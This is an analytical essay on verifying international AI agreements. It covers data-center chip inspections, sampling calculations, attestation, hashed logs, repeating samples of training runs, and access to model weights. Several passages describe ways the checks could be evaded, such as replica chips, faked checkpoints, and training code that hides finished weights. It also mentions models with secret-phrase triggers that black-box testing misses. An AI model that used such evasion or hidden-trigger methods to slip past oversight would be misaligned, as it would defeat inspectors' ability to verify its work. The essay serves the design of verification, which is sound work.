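*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a practical description of an inspection visit. Its methods are meant for enforcing American export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think they could also help monitor international agreements. Before the visit, the company sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the government's records, read the serial numbers of a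 random sample, and test that the equipment works. Avellar and Grunewald don't say how large the sample should be.

The test matters because a serial-number label can be put on a fake. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly put serial-number stickers on non-working replicas, which stood in during an inspection for servers that had already gone to China. An inspector who only read labels would have found nothing missing. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with the secret key inside it, a process known as attestation.

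In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider the harder case of a state determined to hide a violation. They propose that inspectors track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. They also borrow a practice from the IAEA, which checks a nuclear plant's design, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

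But Baker and colleagues class these design checks, like security cameras and searches for hidden clusters of chips, as a supplement to other methods. They think a determined state could get around such measures, or that they cover too little. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective. Both assessments could be right, since it is easier to confirm that exported chips are at their licensed location than to show that a government has no other chips.

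*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the fullest source for the text of a possible treaty. The draft treaty would halt progress towards AI that is far smarter than people at all mental tasks. It covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are AI chips made by the American company Nvidia. Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters, including the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the connections between them. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction.

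The MIRI draft's approach to locating and monitoring chips draws on Baker and colleagues and on *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford. The idea of a chip register dates back at least to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which described a hypothetical treaty requiring states to report the location and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip. Baker and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Shavit for the idea of re-running parts of a training job, which tests what the chips computed rather than where they are.

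None of these proposals seems to include a facility agreement like the OPCW's. The closest is Article VII of the MIRI draft, under which the technical body would use different methods at different clusters, depending on how likely each is to do AI work and how sensitive it is. A military data center might get more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. But the technical body would set the methods, and the article doesn't require it to negotiate a text with the host state for each site. Scher and colleagues also worry that governments might see different rules for different sites as unfair. A common template like the OPCW's might help, because every government could see which terms varied.

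The same article provides for continuous on-site verification, which could include permanent inspectors. With permanent inspectors, an AI facility agreement would resemble those for chemical weapons destruction plants more than one for a Schedule 2 site that inspectors visit every few years.

### Clauses for an imaginary data center

The data center and clauses below are imaginary. The data center has 100,000 AI chips in three halls, A, B and C, with 463 racks in each. Every rack holds 72 chips except one, which holds 64. A fourth hall, D, contains ordinary servers that belong to other customers.

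| Area | What inspectors may do on every visit |
|---|---|
| Halls A, B and C | Walk every aisle, count the racks and choose which ones staff open |
| Spare-parts store and repair room | Count the chips that are not in racks and compare them with the repair log |
| Loading bay | Read delivery and dispatch records |
| Power rooms | Read the meter on the supply to each hall |
| Cooling plant | Read flow and temperature at agreed gauges |
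| Network room | Compare the cables between halls, and those leaving the site, with the declared plan |
| Hall D | Walk the aisles, with special rules for opening anything |

The agreement covers the whole site and describes every building, and the table doesn't limit the inspectors' other rights. The OPCW's model agreement for Schedule 2 sites requires the opening briefing to cover any changes since the last inspection. This rule would also be useful at a data center, where the changes would include every rack that staff had moved, emptied or refilled.

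Power and cooling provide a rough check on the chip count. An H100 draws about 700 watts, according to Scher and colleagues, so 100,000 of them would need 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Another 50,000 chips would add 35 megawatts, which inspectors could hardly miss on the meters. Another 1,000 would add only 0.7 megawatts, or 1 per cent, which could easily be hidden by normal variation in the load. Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, so inspectors can get a second reading from the cooling gauges, which are separate instruments. They still have to look in the racks to find small changes.

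**Seals.** Technicians have to open working racks to replace failed parts, so seals on their doors would soon be broken. The agreement instead allows seals on things that should stay shut, such as the store for retired chips, an unused room or a rack that is switched off. If staff have to break a seal in an emergency, they film it and report it within a day. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in place at nuclear sites, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

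Between visits, inspectors may direct a live video tour, with a member of staff carrying the camera. Each month they may also name ten chips by serial number, which the company must bring to the inspectors' local office within 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest both checks, though they would have companies send the chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If 1 per cent of the chips were missing, one month's requests would have about a 10 per cent chance of including a missing chip, and a year's requests about a 70 per cent chance. Avellar and Grunewald also describe a way to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a trusted server nearby, but note that people who control the network can distort the result.

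### How many chips to check

Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 chips, in random places around the three halls, have been replaced with replicas convincing enough that inspectors who walk the aisles notice nothing. Each chip they check has a 99 per cent chance of being genuine. If they check 299, the chance that all are genuine is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 per cent, so they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one replica.

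This number barely depends on the size of the site. A sample of 299 would work equally well for a million chips, although the missing 1 per cent would then be 10,000 chips.

The replicas might instead fill 14 whole racks. If the inspectors choose racks rather than individual chips, they have to open about 270 of the 1,389 to get the same 95 per cent chance, but they need to check only one chip in each. They would open about as many racks if they drew 299 chips at random from the whole site, because those chips would be in about 269 different racks.

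The problem comes when inspectors try to save time by checking every chip in a few racks.

| What inspectors check | Chance of finding a replica if 1,000 are scattered at random | Chance if they fill 14 racks |
|---|---|---|
| 299 chips drawn from the whole site | 95% | 95% |
| One chip in each of 270 racks | 93% | 95% |
| All 360 chips in 5 racks | 97% | 5% |

The agreement must specify the unit of sampling as well as the number of chips. If it promised only "at least 299 chips", the host could comply by offering five full racks, which contain more than 299 chips but give inspectors almost no protection against replicas that fill whole racks. In the imaginary agreement, inspectors choose 270 racks from the map and check at least one randomly chosen chip in each. At ten minutes a rack, two pairs of inspectors would need 22.5 hours, which fits within the 96 hours of a Schedule 2 inspection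 but takes up nearly all of a 24-hour inspection.

Whether inspectors sample from the register or the halls also affects what they can find. If they draw serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips, they can discover missing chips but not unregistered ones. To find unregistered chips, they have to choose places in the halls, read the serial numbers there and look them up in the register. Choosing racks from the map allows both checks, as long as the inspectors have first made sure that the map shows every rack.

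Negotiators also have to decide how small a loss inspectors must be able to detect. The 2023 paper on nuclear lessons aims for "not many" chips in use at undeclared locations, which is too vague to calculate a sample size. The MIRI draft covers clusters above 16 H100s. If each chip at the imaginary site counted as one H100, inspectors would have to check about 17,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 16 were missing. A sampling clause can't realistically meet that standard, so the agreement would have to accept a larger undetected loss or rely on other evidence.

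Frequent visits make smaller samples more useful. A random sample of 60 chips each month would have a 45 per cent chance of including a replica on any one visit, and about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one over five visits if the replicas are still there each time.

A dishonest host could avoid the racks with replica chips if it drew the sample, but if the inspectors chose alone, the company might suspect them of picking the racks of a customer whose work interested their own governments. In the imaginary agreement, each side secretly writes down a number. They reveal both numbers at the same time, and a program that both sides have examined uses the sum to choose the racks, so neither side can control the result by itself. They do this only after the inspectors have arrived and someone is watching the doors of the halls, to prevent anyone from bringing genuine chips to the chosen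 racks.

The agreement counts a chip as checked only after attestation, in which the chip proves its identity, because reading labels won't expose replicas that carry the right ones. If inspectors read 299 labels but ask only 30 of the chips to prove their identity, they have a 26 per cent chance of finding a replica, rather than the 95 per cent chance they would have if they asked all 299. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand a determined attack. A correct answer could also come from a chip that isn't in the rack in front of the inspector, so for a few chips on each visit, staff switch off the server and inspectors see whether the answers stop.

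### Instruments, live power and coolant

The imaginary agreement borrows the form of the OPCW's equipment table.

| Item | Restriction | Reason | Alternative if inspectors need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | No pictures of screens, customer names or Hall D | Confidentiality | Staff cover the sensitive part and take the picture, and inspectors choose the view |
| Serial-number scanner | No wireless connection | Confidentiality | Inspectors save the readings on the scanner and give the host a copy |
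| Portable power meter | Inspectors may not attach it to live equipment | Safety: electric shock | The site's electrician attaches it while inspectors watch |
| Tools for removing a server | Staff only, and no more than ten servers per visit | Safety: live power and coolant | Attestation, and a look into the open rack |
| Laptop | No connection to the site's network | Confidentiality | Staff export the inventory to a disc that inspectors can read but not change |
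| Data counter for network cables | Only at agreed points, and only for the amount of data | Confidentiality | Staff show the site's own counters at both ends of the cable |

Unlike the OPCW's model, this agreement requires both sides to test every alternative during the initial inspection. An alternative stays in the table only if it works. For example, a photograph of a server passes only if an inspector can read the serial number in it.

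Coolant runs through every server at the imaginary site, so staff must shut a server down and disconnect its hoses before removing it. This interrupts a customer's work and risks a leak, so the table allows only ten removals. Inspectors choose the ten from their sample. If a server is running an important job, staff may delay its removal by up to 12 hours, but inspectors may put a seal on the rack while they wait.

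Accidents could be expensive, since a mistake with one switch might stop a job running on thousands of chips. The OPCW's model agreement leaves claims for damage to international law and the Convention's dispute procedure, but a data center company would probably want more specific terms. The imaginary agreement bars inspectors from touching any equipment, which should at least make it clearer who caused the damage, and it sets out how the two sides preserve evidence after an accident.

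**Network measurement points.** If a site has declared that it only runs finished AI models, inspectors can check that the connections between its racks are as slow as it declared. This check is useful because, as Scher and colleagues point out, training a new model with the methods of 2025 required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors need to see the cables and switches, but not the data.

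Baker and colleagues would go further and use devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or even individual chips. Sampling data between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware. The devices would also be useless if the data was encrypted and nobody shared the key. The imaginary agreement therefore puts simple counters on the cables between halls and those leaving the site, while the rules on logs cover the contents of the data.

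Permanent power sensors involve a similar choice. Measuring each chip separately would take 100,000 sensors, while measuring each rack would take only 1,389 but, as Baker and colleagues note, with a larger margin of error. The company would worry that a foreign device could spy on its work or damage it, and the inspectors that the company could tamper with the device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine a simple, public design, take apart a random sample of the devices and keep the rest off the internet. An agreement could fix how many devices the host may take apart before installation and how many the inspectors may check on each visit.

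### Other customers' equipment

Many companies rent space in data centers they don't own. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues ask countries to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers, because mixing makes monitoring harder. But they concede that mixing is common and that ending it might cause more problems than it solved.

At the imaginary site, Hall D has 40 locked cages, each rented by a different customer. A hospital or bank might object strongly to foreign inspectors near its servers, but inspectors need to know that none of the cages contains undeclared AI chips. Under the agreement, inspectors first read the power meter for each cage. They then choose four cages at random and look in from the door after staff have covered screens and labels. If a cage uses more power than its declared equipment could use, staff must open it or show the inspectors where the power goes.

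The power reading is the main way to detect hidden AI chips. At 700 watts each, 72 chips would draw about 50 kilowatts, which should stand out in a cage that is supposed to hold a few storage servers. Choosing four cages to look into gives only a 10 per cent chance of seeing inside any particular one, so that check mainly guards against a faulty meter. Both checks could still miss a few chips.

The company also has to be able to grant the access it promises. If its contract with the bank bars anyone else from opening the cage, inspectors won't get inside under the agreement unless national law overrides the contract. It would be safer for the company to write the inspection rules into its contracts before the first visit.

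### Beyond the chip count

Even a perfect count of the chips doesn't show what they computed. All 100,000 could be in the right racks and still be used for a month on a forbidden training run. Inspectors can use physical checks more reliably to confirm that chips are switched off, because they can seal the power supply and watch the meter. The MIRI draft relies on this as a last resort. If the technical body can't be sure that a cluster isn't doing forbidden work, the operator has to switch it off, and inspectors or other approved methods confirm that it stays off.

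An undeclared data center has no facility agreement, so inspectors need to find it first. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. They would have countries register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day but allow two years for the smallest. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would struggle to find a data center that a state built underwater, or training that it spread over many small sites.

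Counting chips at declared sites can help with the search for missing ones. Suppose that manufacturers' sales records show deliveries of 130,000 chips to a country. If inspectors confirm 100,000 at declared sites and the country has certificates for the destruction of 10,000, it has to explain where the other 20,000 are. This is the same calculation as for the 43 tonnes of thiodiglycol, but for a whole country. The method doesn't work for chips that smugglers kept out of the records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

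The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections of suspected buildings, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in each country. But all members of the draft's Executive Council must approve each inspection, and at first the only members would be the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own secret data center. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state has no vote on a challenge inspection.

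## Agreeing access to an AI lab's logs and model weights

To learn what the chips in a data center computed, inspectors need information from the AI lab that used them. The lab's logs can show which jobs ran and how it trained a model, and the model weights are what the training produced. Many of the terms that facility agreements set for a chemical plant's production records would also work for logs, but weights need stricter protection.

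### Records that could show what ran

Suppose a single lab uses all 100,000 chips in the imaginary data center. The lab would have several records that could help inspectors, but each could also mislead them.

| Record | What it can show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Job schedule | Which chips worked on which job, and when | A forbidden job can have a harmless name |
| Training code and settings | How the lab says it trained the model | The chips may have run different code |
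| Training data, in order | What the model learned from | The lab can leave some of it out |
| Checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training | How the model changed along the way | The lab can invent one or take it from another run |
| Network records | How much data moved, and when | Encryption hides the contents |
| Power records | When the chips were busy | Permitted and forbidden training can look the same |

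Inspectors can start by checking whether the job schedule accounts for all the chips' time. Over 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If the schedule shows 60 million for training, 8 million for running finished models and 2 million idle, the lab has to explain the other 2 million, which is enough to run about 2,800 chips for the full 30 days.

A lab could hide forbidden work by overstating how long its permitted jobs took. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors calculate how many operations a declared job needed and assume that the chips did them efficiently. But efficiency varies with the type of work, from below 1 per cent of a chip's maximum speed to around 90 per cent. Suppose inspectors assume 50 per cent, which developers commonly reach in training. A job that needs 30 million chip-hours at that rate takes 37.5 million at 40 per cent, so an honest lab with slower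 code would seem to be hiding 7.5 million chip-hours. An agreement could prevent such disputes by fixing the assumed efficiency for each type of job after a trial during the initial inspection.

Network records could reveal a job that the lab didn't declare. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device for all traffic in and out of a data center. The device would keep a timestamped fingerprint of the traffic, and the lab would later have to show that its declared jobs account for it. Fingerprints take up much less space than the traffic itself. Baker and colleagues estimate that copying all traffic passing a single measurement point inside a cluster would fill a 1-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. So far, the gateway is only a schematic design.

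### Depositing fingerprints early

A lab that first hands over its logs when inspectors arrive has had time to edit them. It can rule out later edits, without showing the logs to anyone, by depositing a cryptographic hash of each file as soon as the file is complete. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash. If the lab shows inspectors a log a year later, they can compute its hash and compare it with the one deposited.

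The lab can cover all its files with a single deposit. It can hash each file, hash the results in pairs, and repeat this until only one hash is left, which it deposits. To prove later that a particular file was among 1,000, it has to reveal only that file and about ten of the intermediate hashes.

Hashing takes little time and is already familiar to developers. *Verde* (2025), which describes a system for settling disputes about training runs, reports that hashing checkpoints takes negligible time compared with the training itself. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that hash checks were important in the developer's own large training runs, where they catch hardware faults and programming errors.

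However, a hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since the deposit. A lab can just as easily deposit the hash of a false log. The deposit is therefore most useful if the lab has to make it before it knows what would make a false log convincing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that a lab commit to its data and settings before training starts.

Shavit also proposes tying the records to the hardware. Each chip would save the part of the weights in its memory at random moments and log a hash of it, and the lab would have to produce a training record that leads to that snapshot. Suppose each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching forbidden runs on the scale of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, inspectors would need to examine about 770 of the lab's 100,000 chips a year. For runs the size of GPT-3, a model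 from 2020, they would need to examine about 24,300. The method requires chips with suitable firmware that the lab can't secretly alter.

### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Inspectors could repeat an entire training run, but it would cost as much as the original. As Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out, a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Researchers therefore propose repeating only a sample of the run, an idea that goes back at least to *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020). Combining several of the proposals gives a procedure like this:

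1. Before training, the lab deposits hashes of its code, settings and data. A public formula turns the data's hashes into a number that determines both the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the lab saves checkpoints at regular intervals and deposits their hashes. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. After the lab has deposited the hashes, a random draw selects the segments to check. *SciCheck* (2026) takes the random number from something that doesn't yet exist at the time of the deposit, such as the next entry in a blockchain.
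4. The lab loads the files for those segments onto a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The inspectors check that the files match their hashes.
5. The cluster starts from the first checkpoint of each segment, repeats the training with the recorded data, and compares the result with the lab's next checkpoint.
6. The inspectors run cheaper tests on all the other segments.

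The formula in step 1 is meant to stop the lab from inventing a harmless dataset afterwards. Changing even one bit of the data would produce a different starting point and order, which would no longer fit the saved checkpoints.

Two honest runs rarely end with exactly the same weights, so step 5 needs a tolerance. Choi and colleagues divide the gap between the two results by the average distance that the weights moved during the segment:

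error = |R − E| ÷ ½(|R − S| + |E − S|)

Here S is the starting checkpoint, E is the lab's recorded result, R is the result of the repeat, and the bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. If the weights moved 101 units in the lab's run and 99 in the repeat, and the two results are 5 units apart, the error is 5 per cent. A made-up checkpoint would normally give a much larger error.

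Suppose the lab trained a model on all 100,000 chips for 90 days and faked 5 per cent of the segments. Inspectors who repeat 59 randomly chosen segments have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one fake. As with the samples of chips, the number they need to check hardly depends on the total, so shorter segments greatly reduce the computing needed, although they require more checkpoints.

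| Segments in the run | Share of the training repeated | Time on a trusted cluster of 5,000 chips | Storage if each checkpoint takes 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9% | 106 days | 2,000 terabytes |
| 10,000 | 0.59% | 11 days | 20,000 terabytes |

Two terabytes holds a trillion weights at two bytes each, but real checkpoints would be larger because they also contain other data needed to resume training. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by holding a draw after each pass through the data, after which the trainer can delete everything not drawn. If the imaginary lab held a weekly draw, it would have to keep about 1,600 terabytes of recent checkpoints, plus those for the segments already drawn.

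The agreement would have to set both the length of a segment and the number of segments inspectors may repeat. Otherwise, the lab could save checkpoints so rarely that repeating a segment would take too much compute.

Choi and colleagues estimate that their less compute-intensive tests for step 6 take 1.3 per cent as much computing power as the original training, not counting any repeated segments. With 10,000 segments, the two checks together would need roughly 2 per cent. That might be tolerable, since Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

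The tests that take less computation rely on the fact that a model does slightly better on data it has just learned from. Choi and colleagues tried them on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. When they joined the records of two different runs, the weights jumped at the join. Repeating a random sample of segments would probably miss this jump, because only one segment is false. They then hid the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, but the invented checkpoints failed the memory test because the model hadn't learned from the data in the record.

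The tests are weaker against a lab that secretly adds data, because inspectors can't test for documents they don't know about. Repeating a segment can reveal the extra data if the inspectors choose a segment that contains it, but a modest amount spread over a few segments would escape both checks. The procedure is therefore better suited to verifying a limit on the total amount of training than a ban on particular documents.

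It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model helps produce its own training data during training, so nobody can fix the data in advance. This is a serious gap because developers now use reinforcement learning to improve their models' reasoning and programming.

The training code could also be deceptive. Baker and colleagues describe a program that appears to train a model but copies finished weights hidden in the "data". They would require the code to follow the standard structure of a training program, which would make an instruction to copy weights harder to hide. They warn that researchers have done few experiments on these defences, so new attacks may get past them.

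Shavit sees an advantage in keeping some tests secret, as the IAEA does, because the lab has to commit to its records without knowing how inspectors will examine them. An agreement that listed every test would lose this advantage. A better agreement would list the files the lab has to load, the computing time available and the form of the answer, and let the inspectors choose the tests.

### Results that don't repeat exactly

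Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a number format that AI chips often use. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. But if a chip adds the last two numbers first, it has to round −65,503 to −65,504 because the format can't store −65,503, and the total becomes 0. Training involves a huge number of such sums, so small differences can build up.

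*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found that repeated training on one type of Nvidia chip gave identical results, but training on different types gave fundamentally different models. Under the paper's method, the trainer records its rounding decisions so that the auditor can copy them. In an unoptimised prototype, this increased the auditor's time by 30 to 70 per cent and the trainer's by 20 to 40 per cent, a delay that a lab would be unlikely to accept on a 90-day run.

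Badash and colleagues instead worked out how several types of Nvidia chip round and add numbers, and reproduced their matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. The results matched exactly in all 100,000 randomly generated tests. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training, and checking this way doesn't slow down the original run. But the method doesn't yet cover every operation in a modern AI model, and ordinary processors would be slow at repeating long segments of a run.

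The simplest solution is to require the trusted cluster to have the same chip types and software versions as the data center. This could be expensive, especially if the lab designs its own chips. The two sides could set the tolerance by repeating some honest segments during the initial inspection and measuring the errors. The inspectors should choose those segments, because a dishonest lab would benefit from a trial with unusually large errors.

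If a segment still fails, *Verde* describes how to find the training step where two versions of the same training first differ. Both sides save N checkpoints within the disputed segment and compare hashes to find the first checkpoint that differs. They then do the same for the interval just before that checkpoint, and continue until they reach a single step. The repeated training adds up to 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ and so on, or 1/(N − 1), of the disputed segment, which is about 1 per cent if N is 100. However, comparing hashes works only if honest results match exactly. Otherwise, a difference in rounding would make the two sides search for a violation when there was none.

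These checks aren't ready for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates methods for proving how a lab trained a model as still needing research and development. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proof of training, and only three include rerunning declared work.

### Why weights are different from a chemical sample

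Inspectors can use a sample of thiodiglycol to learn what is in one batch. If someone steals the sample, the company loses a few grams of product and perhaps some information about its purity, and the thief would still need a factory to make more. The weights of an AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fit on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own chips, make more copies and try to remove its safeguards. The lab has no reliable way to check that they have deleted it.

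The four-way split used for chemical samples would work badly for model weights, because giving four parties a copy would create three more places from which someone could steal them.

Inspectors don't need their own reference copy of a file if they have its hash. The lab could still delete the file, so an agreement should treat a missing file as an unresolved question.

Inspectors could have anything from the hash alone to their own copy of the weights.

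| Level of access | What it can establish | Added risk of theft or leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Hash only | Whether this is the same file as before | Almost none |
| Questions through an interface | How the model answers the questions asked | The answers could help others imitate the model |
| Tests on the lab's own machines | How the model behaves after agreed changes, and some of what happens inside it | A test program could smuggle out part of the weights |
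| Full access to internals in a sealed room | Almost anything that current methods can find | Inspectors could leave with technical secrets, or with weights if the isolation fails |
| A copy taken away | The same, with no time limit | Theft of the whole product |

**Hash only.** A hash can link other checks, for example by showing that the weights a lab tested are the same as those it later released. It does not reveal what the model can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that secure hardware could compute the hash during testing and again when the model is in use. It estimates that this would take one to four years to develop, and leaves open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

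With black-box access, evaluators question a model through an interface and see its answers but not its internal calculations. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations have this level of access. The lab keeps the weights, and evaluators can work from their own offices.

Black-box testing is limited because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 prompts of a certain type, 1,000 random prompts of that type have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. If the behaviour depends on a secret phrase, random prompts will almost certainly miss it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes black-box methods as unreliable for finding such hidden triggers.

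**Tests on the lab's own machines.** Evaluators can learn more if they see some of the model's internal values or retrain it slightly to find out what it can do without its safeguards. They don't necessarily need a copy of the model for this. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run any process they like on the model without copying its weights. The lab would still want to control the output, since a program that can read the weights could include them in what it outputs.

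**Clean rooms.** *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean rooms", isolated environments for analysing sensitive information, and "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. Limiting how much data can leave a clean room can make stealing the weights very slow. At 1 megabyte a day, copying 2 terabytes would take about 5,500 years. But a megabyte is enough to describe the lab's training methods, so staff would also have to check what leaves, and they can't check what an inspector remembers.

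It is hard to think of a routine question that would justify letting inspectors take away a copy of the model weights. They might want one if they suspected that the lab had tampered with the testing machines, but a trusted cluster could address that concern while keeping the weights on site. An agreement could therefore rule out copies without denying inspectors much that they need.

### Releasing only the answer

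If people examine the weights or logs in a sealed room, secrecy still depends on those people not revealing what they saw. Several methods would instead let a computer examine them and release only the information both sides had agreed to share, such as whether a training run passed the checks.

The trusted cluster is the simplest option. In Shavit's design, the inspectors never see the raw data. The cluster needs no new mathematics, but both sides have to trust its machines, which is difficult if one side designed or manufactured the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of the chips and examining them under a microscope. They also suggest using software much simpler than an ordinary operating system, since it would have fewer places to hide something.

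Confidential computing processes data in protected areas of a chip that are supposed to stop even the machine's owner from reading it. The chip can also sign a statement about which program it ran. Inspectors could use this on the lab's own hardware, without a separate cluster. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training from its intermediate calculations, warns that AI work run this way can still leak information or be attacked through the host machine. A company worried about its competitors may accept that risk, but the protection is less reassuring against a state that physically controls the chips.

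Zero-knowledge proofs offer the strongest guarantee. They let a lab prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data used in it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, or that each training step used the declared data and weights. Another type of proof shows that a model reaches a certain score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computation it requires doesn't increase with the number of training steps. But *OVIG* describes current proof systems as still computationally demanding and difficult to use for the routine training of large models. They seem more promising for small updates to a model, since most of its weights stay the same.

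As of late 2026, an agreement would therefore probably have to rely on a trusted cluster, perhaps with confidential computing as a second layer of protection.

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. Suppose inspectors may ask whether one of the lab's secret settings is above a value of their choice. With 20 such questions, they could identify the setting's exact value from about a million possibilities. An agreement therefore has to limit both the number of answers and the subjects they cover.

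### Clauses for an imaginary lab

The following clauses are illustrations, and all their numbers are invented. Their structure is based on the OPCW's attachments on records, sampling and confidentiality. The list of records is a minimum, as it is at a Schedule 2 site.

| Record | What inspectors get | What the lab may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Job schedule for every chip | The full schedule, to read at the lab | Names of staff and projects, which it replaces with codes |
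| Training code, settings and data | Hashes before the run starts, and checks of the files on the trusted cluster | The contents, outside the cluster |
| Checkpoints | Hashes every day, and checks of the drawn segments on the trusted cluster | The weights themselves |
| Power and network records | Hourly totals for each hall | The contents of the traffic |
| Customers' prompts and the model's answers | The number per day, and checks of a random sample on the trusted cluster | The text, outside the cluster |

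The lab adds a long random number to each file before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could work out the contents of a short record, such as a project name, by hashing likely names until one matched.

The lab keeps 5,000 chips ready as a trusted cluster. Inspectors may rerun up to 60 segments of each large training run and test any model from such a run through an interface for ten working days. The agreement covers all models trained beyond a certain threshold, because a list of named models would soon be out of date.

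Before any test in which a model can run programs or use other software, staff disconnect the testing machines from the internet and from the lab's other systems. Inspectors and staff then try to reach an outside address from those machines, and the test begins only if they cannot connect. Negotiating these steps on the day of the test would be unwise, since a mistake could let the model affect computers unrelated to the inspection.

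For each segment, the cluster releases only "pass", "fail" or "unclear". If the result is "unclear", the lab has 48 hours to explain it or help narrow it down. If it can't, the inspectors report the segment as unresolved. The inspectors may also take away up to 1 megabyte of written notes per visit. The lab may remove trade secrets from the notes but must offer another way to support the same finding, as a chemical plant must when it restricts equipment.

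**Confidentiality.** Inspectors leave phones and drives outside the room, and can't work for a competing AI developer for two years afterwards. The OPCW's model agreement has an attachment on inspectors' contacts with the press, which would be useful at an AI lab because a remark about an unreleased model could move share prices. If inspectors may need to consult a document again, the lab keeps the document and the inspectors keep its hash. This arrangement partly replaces the dual control container used at a chemical plant.

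These clauses would settle who may read the job schedule, but not what every job was for. Suppose the schedule lists a job of 2 million chip-hours as "internal testing". The job produced no new model, so the lab says it has no checkpoints to show. The inspectors suspect it was a training run. They could ask for the job's code and repeat part of the job on the trusted cluster, but the clause on segments covers only declared training. A better agreement would require the lab to keep enough information to repeat a sample of any job above a certain size, whatever the lab called it.

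Updates would cause a more frequent problem. If the lab adjusts a released model every week, its hash changes every week, and the hash can't show whether an update corrected a spelling mistake or removed a safeguard. Testing the model from scratch after every update would take more inspectors than anyone is likely to employ, so the agreement could require the lab to deposit a record of each update and let inspectors choose a few at random to repeat. Most updates use far less computing power than the original training, so repeating one in full should be affordable. But a small update can greatly change what a model will do, which makes it hard to agree in advance on a size below which inspectors can ignore updates.

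## Who would sign for AI sites, and whether the agreements could keep up

The clauses for the imaginary lab would have little effect unless someone with power over the lab had signed them. Under the Convention, the host state and the OPCW sign the agreements for chemical plants. AI has no such treaty, and no international body has inspectors to send. A government or company that wanted standing terms for an AI site today would have to find other signatories, and the choice of signatories affects what happens if one side changes its mind.

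### Three possible pairs of signatories

| Who signs | Who can compel access | Who can withdraw | Who answers for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state and an international body | The state, through its courts and permits | The state, by leaving the treaty | The inspector, but not necessarily the body |
| A company and its national regulator | The regulator, with fines or a warrant | Nobody, unless the law changes or the company leaves the market | The official and the state, under national law |
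| A company and an outside evaluator | Nobody, beyond what a court would enforce under the contract | Either side, on the contract's terms | The evaluator, under the contract |

An agreement between a state and an international body gives other governments the most assurance, because the company can't end it and the inspectors don't work for the host. But the state can still leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a member withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

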